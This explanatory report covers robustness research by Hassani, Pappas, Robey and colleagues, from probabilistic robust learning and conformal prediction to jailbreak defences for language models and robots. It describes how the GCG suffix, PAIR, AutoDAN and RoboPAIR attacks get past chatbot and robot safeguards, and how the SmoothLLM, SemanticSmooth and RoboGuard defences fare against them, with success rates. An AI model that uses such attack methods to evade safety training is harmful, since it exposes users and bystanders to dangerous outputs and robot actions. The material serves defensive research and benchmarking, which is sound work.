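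| Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Correct for at least 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method kept almost all of the ordinary accuracy and beat the best alternative by 5.65 points when inputs were changed at random. But it was as vulnerable to deliberate attacks as ordinary training. Its guarantee assumes that changes are drawn at random from a known distribution, so it does not cover changes chosen by an attacker.

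The second part of Robey's thesis deals with natural changes such as fog and rain, which are not uniform random noise. One approach trains a separate network to imitate a change, such as a different brightness, and then uses it to produce altered training images. Another extends the idea of "most instead of all" to whole settings, such as different hospitals, and aims for a model that does well in most of them. The third part covers language models, for which Robey and his supervisors developed the defence SmoothLLM.

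### Adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game

If an attacker chooses the changes to an input, adversarial training remains the main practical defence. Researchers usually describe it as a zero-sum game in which the defender tries to minimise the classifier's errors and the attacker tries to maximise them. Errors are hard to optimise directly because an answer is either right or wrong, so both players use a smooth substitute. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

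Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argued that substituting a loss for the error works for the defender but not for the attacker. The loss is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so the defender can limit the error by minimizing the loss. But an attacker who maximizes the loss is not guaranteed to increase the error.

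In a version of their example with 100 classes, one change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 2 percent and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99 classes. The correct class still has the highest probability, so the classifier is right, but the loss is 3.9. Another change gives the correct class 49 percent and a wrong class 51 percent, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first change and fails to fool the classifier.

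They solve this by having the attacker instead maximise the amount by which the score of some wrong class exceeds that of the correct one. If the largest achievable difference is positive, the attack succeeds, and if not, no successful attack exists. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy loss. Because the players now have different objectives, the game is no longer zero-sum.

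The main experiment concerned robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness to attacks on new images peaks during training and then declines. With standard PGD training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 46.7 percent at its best to 39.9 percent at the end. With the new method, it fell only from 45.7 to 45.4 percent. The new method prevented the decline but did not reach a higher peak, and stopping PGD training at the right moment works about as well. Under a stronger attack, APGD, the difference at the end of training was also smaller, at 44.1 percent versus 42.6 percent.

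The new search was more clearly useful for testing. On nine leading robust models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times as fast on average. But the number of searches per image grows with the number of classes, from nine on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to 999 with a thousand classes.

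The argument assumes that the attacker finds the largest possible difference. In a deep network, a search along the gradient may find a smaller one, and the measured robustness is then too high. Unlike a bound from LipSDP, the 45 percent figure is a test result that a better attack could lower.

### Prediction sets and cautious decisions

Hassani and Pappas also worked on conformal prediction, which guarantees that a model's set of answers contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

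Suppose a model estimates the probability of several diseases from a patient's records. A hospital runs it on 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and gives each patient a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true disease, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The hospital takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.8, as its cutoff. For a new patient, it lists every disease with a score of at most 0.8, meaning a probability of at least 20 percent.

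The list has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true disease. The new patient's score is the hundredth, and if this patient comes from the same population as the others, the score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces long lists.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), by Shayan Kiyani, Pappas, Aaron Roth and Hassani, shows how someone, such as a doctor, should act on such a list if they care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average outcome. They should consider the worst case on the list for each action and choose the action whose worst case is best.

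For example, suppose the model gives a patient a 75 percent probability of flu, 20 percent of pneumonia and 5 percent of a blood clot, and the list contains flu and pneumonia. Rest is worth 10 points for flu and 0 for pneumonia, antibiotics are worth 6 and 8, and neither helps against a clot. Rest has the higher average value, 7.5 points against 6.1. But its worst case on the list is 0, while antibiotics are worth at least 6, so the cautious doctor chooses antibiotics. If the doctor always decides this way, at least 90 percent of patients get at least the worst-case value calculated for their treatment.

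Kiyani and colleagues proved that this rule is best for a doctor who knows only the list and its coverage. Even a doctor who knew every probability exactly could not do better, provided the lists are designed for the decision at hand. The goal is to make the promised value as high as possible on average while keeping the promise in 90 percent of cases. A good list may therefore leave out an unlikely disease if including it would force a much worse treatment, and fuller lists for other patients make up for the omission.

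Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds such lists from any model's probabilities and uses past cases to adjust a single number so that the coverage holds. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the decisions become less valuable, but the coverage still holds. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, the algorithm achieved higher value than existing conformal methods at every risk level they tried.

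The 90 percent is an average over patients, so coverage could be 95 percent for four-fifths of them and only 70 percent for the rest. Designing lists for the highest average value can make this worse, because it may concentrate the failures on patients for whom safety would reduce that value most. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to separate guarantees for groups chosen in advance, such as age groups. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual from a limited number of cases without further assumptions.

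The guarantee also requires new patients to resemble past ones statistically, a condition called exchangeability. If the hospital buys a different scanner or begins to treat a different population, the true coverage can fall well below 90 percent, and the method does not detect the drop. An adversary who alters the input also breaks the condition.

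## Safety of language models and robots, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Hassani and his colleagues turned from image classifiers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to the jailbreaks that get past their safety training. A jailbreak's success is harder to measure than a classifier's errors, because deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgement, whereas a photograph of a stop sign has a correct label.

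### SmoothLLM

In July 2023 researchers outside Penn published GCG, an attack that adds a suffix, a string of apparently meaningless characters chosen by a computer search, to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that these suffixes are fragile. For some kinds of random change, altering a tenth of a suffix's characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1 percent. Plain language is less fragile, and in the ASSET Center's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, Robey gives the example of a 200-character prompt that a person can still understand after ten characters have changed.

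SmoothLLM, which Robey developed with Wong, Hassani and Pappas, exploits this difference. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly alters some characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defence cannot detect whether the prompt contains a suffix. The language model answers every copy, and a separate judge program labels each answer harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers with the winning label. The idea comes from randomised smoothing, an older method that protects image classifiers by voting over noisy copies of a picture. A journal version of the paper appeared in 2025.

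Suppose each of five copies independently defeats an attack with probability 0.8. The majority defeats it if at least three copies do, which has probability

10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942.

With ten copies, the probability of defeating the attack rises to 0.994, partly because a tie counts as harmless. But voting helps only if a single copy is more likely than not to defeat the attack. If a single copy's probability is 0.4, it falls to 0.317 with a vote among five copies.

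The paper's guarantee assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and works otherwise. Under that assumption, the share of altered copies that defeat the attack can be calculated. The average attack prompt for Llama 2, an open model from 2023, had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10 percent of the prompt changes 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix. About 99 percent of copies defeat the attack if five changes are enough to break it, but only about 78 percent do if it takes eight.

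Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna, another open model of that year, and 51 percent of the time on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1 percent when it used more than six copies and random character swaps. With only two copies, the rates fell to 13.9 and 3.1 percent, because an attack then has to succeed on both. Robey and his co-authors also tuned GCG against a simplified version of SmoothLLM, but the resulting attacks were no stronger than the originals.

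The defence requires more computation, because a model given ten altered copies of a question must generate ten answers, even when the question is harmless. The alterations also make the questions harder for the model to answer correctly. With 20 copies and only 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

### Attacks in ordinary language

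The group also built PAIR, an automated test that got past the safeguards of several chatbots. GRASP Lab's *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* describes how the group's automated test for robots, RoboPAIR, got past the safeguards of three robot systems.

SmoothLLM was weaker against PAIR, whose prompts read as ordinary sentences, and only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Character noise works if it destroys the attack but leaves a harmless question readable. An attack that relies on the meaning of its words also stays readable, so it survives the noise.

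Hassani, Pappas, Robey and Wong responded with SemanticSmooth, which they developed with researchers at UC Santa Barbara and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents the method, which rewrites each copy of the prompt, for example by summarising, paraphrasing or translating it, instead of scrambling characters. A small trained network selects the kinds of rewriting that suit the prompt. It tends to choose summaries for attacks, because a summary can drop the framing that misled the model, and spelling corrections for harmless requests, because they change little.

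Ji and colleagues tested both defences on Vicuna with prompts that had already worked on the undefended model. They also tested another group's defence, Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains. AutoDAN is another attack that produces readable text.

| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
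| SmoothLLM, character swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% |

SmoothLLM stopped GCG completely, but about half of the readable attacks got through, and the model followed far fewer harmless instructions. SemanticSmooth kept almost all of the model's usefulness. Its advantage narrowed when attackers could work directly against the defended model, with PAIR succeeding 34 percent of the time against SemanticSmooth, 48 percent against SmoothLLM and 76 percent with no defence.

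Later papers questioned the guarantee. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that GCG's success rate on Llama 2 and Vicuna falls gradually as more characters change and never quite reaches zero, so the k-unstable assumption rarely holds. They replaced it with a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. On Llama 2, six changed characters are enough for an ε of 5 percent. The revised guarantee fits real attacks better, but it requires measuring k and ε separately for each model and type of attack, so it doesn't cover new types of attack that nobody has measured.

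Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) make a more basic objection in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They argue that a fluent jailbreak has no short, fragile part, and that breaking it would take more changes than SmoothLLM makes, so the theorem guarantees no protection. They tested six defences on six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, and found that character noise raised the attacks' success rate.

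### JailbreakBench

By 2024 researchers had developed many attacks and defences, but they tested them in different ways. Some withheld their prompts, and others relied on commercial models that changed without notice. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set out a common test. Hassani, Pappas, Dobriban, Wong and Robey wrote the paper with researchers from EPFL, ETH Zurich and Sony AI.

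JailbreakBench standardizes the requests, model settings and scoring method. It has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to reveal defences that refuse anything that sounds suspicious. It also includes a leaderboard and a public archive of attack prompts and responses, so that others can repeat a test.

The scoring method makes a large difference. Chao and colleagues tested six automatic judges against three experts' labels of jailbreak responses and 100 harmless examples. A common judge that looks for set phrases matched the reference labels only 56 percent of the time and flagged 64 percent of harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama 3 70B, an open model the team gave written judging instructions, matched them 90.7 percent of the time and became the standard judge.

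Three of the group's own papers show why a common test was necessary. Each measured how well SmoothLLM defended GPT-3.5 against PAIR. The SmoothLLM paper reported that the defence cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29. In JailbreakBench the rate fell from 71 to 5 percent, and in the SemanticSmooth paper only from 92 to 60 percent. The papers used different requests and judges, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the defence. GCG's success rate on an undefended Llama 2 also differed, at 51 percent in the SmoothLLM paper and 3 percent in JailbreakBench, which Chao and colleagues attribute mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

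On the common test, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80 to 4 percent, but reduced that of a hand-written jailbreak template only from 90 to 73 percent. The success rate of an attack that combines a template with a randomly searched suffix fell from 78 to 56 percent on GPT-4, but the attack failed completely on a defended Llama 2. These attacks were not tailored to the defence, so the figures are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

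### SmoothLLM in later evaluations

In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, SmoothLLM is mostly a baseline, and usually a weak one. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), attacks succeeded against it 30.3 percent of the time, the highest rate in its group of guardrails. It also blocked a relatively large share of harmless requests. Its main advantage was needing almost no extra memory.

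A newer smoothing defence outperformed SmoothLLM in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). When attackers adapted their prompts to SmoothLLM, they succeeded 60 percent of the time on Vicuna, 40 percent on GPT-3.5, 28 percent on Qwen2.5 and 8 percent on Llama 2. These differences suggest that much of the protection comes from the model's own safety training. Pratap and colleagues similarly concluded that, for a given type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

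The models have also changed. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models. The average success rate was 59 percent on GPT-3.5, but 17 percent on OpenAI's o1-mini and 23 percent on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But newer models are not always safer. The rate on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, was 62 percent.

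This makes results for a defence harder to interpret. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B defended by SmoothLLM. Success rates ranged from 0 to 60 percent and averaged 20 percent. They caution that such figures can mislead readers who don't know how often the attacks succeed without the defence. They also studied agents, which are models that plan, remember and use software tools. An agent can take an unsafe step and still give a final answer that looks safe, and SmoothLLM's vote covers only answers.

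### Guardrails for robots

An unsafe action by a robot can injure someone. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Ravichandran, Robey, Hassani, Pappas and Vijay Kumar, the dean of Penn Engineering, describe RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. A journal accepted the paper in February 2026.

RoboGuard is for robots that use a language model to turn a user's request into a list of actions, such as "go to region 2" or "inspect the door". The designer first gives it a description of the robot and some general rules. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, harm no one physically and avoid hazardous areas. These rules are too general to determine whether a particular action is safe, so RoboGuard works in two stages.

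In the first stage, a second language model receives the rules and the robot's current map, which lists the regions the robot can reach and the objects in them. It applies each rule to the map step by step and writes the result as formal constraints. If the map shows a chemical spill in region 2, for example, the rule about hazardous areas becomes "never go to region 2". This model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request cannot reach it directly.

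The second stage uses no language model. It translates the constraints into a finite-state machine and feeds it the planned actions one by one. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the plan obeys every constraint and the robot may proceed. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan. The paper describes the replacement as following the original plan as far as safety allows, but the published algorithm returns the safety constraints in place of the whole plan.

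Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the original plan was. The proof does not cover the first stage. If the second language model fails to identify a danger, RoboGuard will enforce an incomplete list of constraints.

To test RoboGuard, the researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful tasks and ran all 70 in simulated small indoor, large indoor and outdoor settings, for a total of 210 runs per attack. GPT-4o served as both the robot's planner and RoboGuard's language model.

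| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with full access to RoboGuard and the map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. Against the best-informed attacker, it let through about 11 of the 210 unsafe plans. It failed when the first stage missed a constraint, for instance because it did not identify a hammer as a possible weapon. In a separate test in the office building, removing the step-by-step reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

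The team also ran 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot. Under RoboPAIR, all 35 succeeded when RoboGuard was off, and none succeeded when it was on. Even if the trials were independent, zero failures in 35 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent. In one trial, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot's sensors detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

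That trial also shows how much the system's safety depends on its map. If the sensors miss a person, no constraint protects that person, and Ravichandran and colleagues list this among the system's limits. The kind of logic they used is also poorly suited to dangers that depend on speed and momentum, such as braking too late.

### Hassani's public position

In 2025 Hassani gave a tutorial on jailbreaks and defences at ICML, one of the main conferences on machine learning. According to Penn Engineering's *Grounded Generative Intelligence for Safe and Efficient Physical AI* (2025), he, Pappas and Kumar were the investigators that October on a project to make robots with language models safer and less dependent on remote servers, which are hard to reach from a forest or a disaster area.

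Hassani's fullest public statement on safety is *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper he wrote with eight co-authors in *Science Robotics*. It argues that robots need layers of safeguards that take their surroundings into account. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Hassani and his co-authors recommend that developers write explicit rules into the instructions that a robot's model always receives, add safety checks at several stages of the system, and include information about safety in the training data.

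"Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end," Hassani told GRASP Lab. He said that it has to extend from the rules that shape a robot's decisions to the checks that monitor its behaviour. His co-author Pappas said that robots need to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous, as when a robot asked to pour hot water would pour it onto someone's hand instead of into a mug. Robey, another co-author, said that it was often enough for older robots to shut down at preset limits, because their designers could foresee most of the risks.

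RoboGuard's dependence on its map supports Hassani's point, but extra checks help only to the extent that they miss different dangers. Two checks that each miss 5 percent of dangers will together miss 0.25 percent if their errors are independent, but may still miss close to 5 percent if both rely on the same faulty map.
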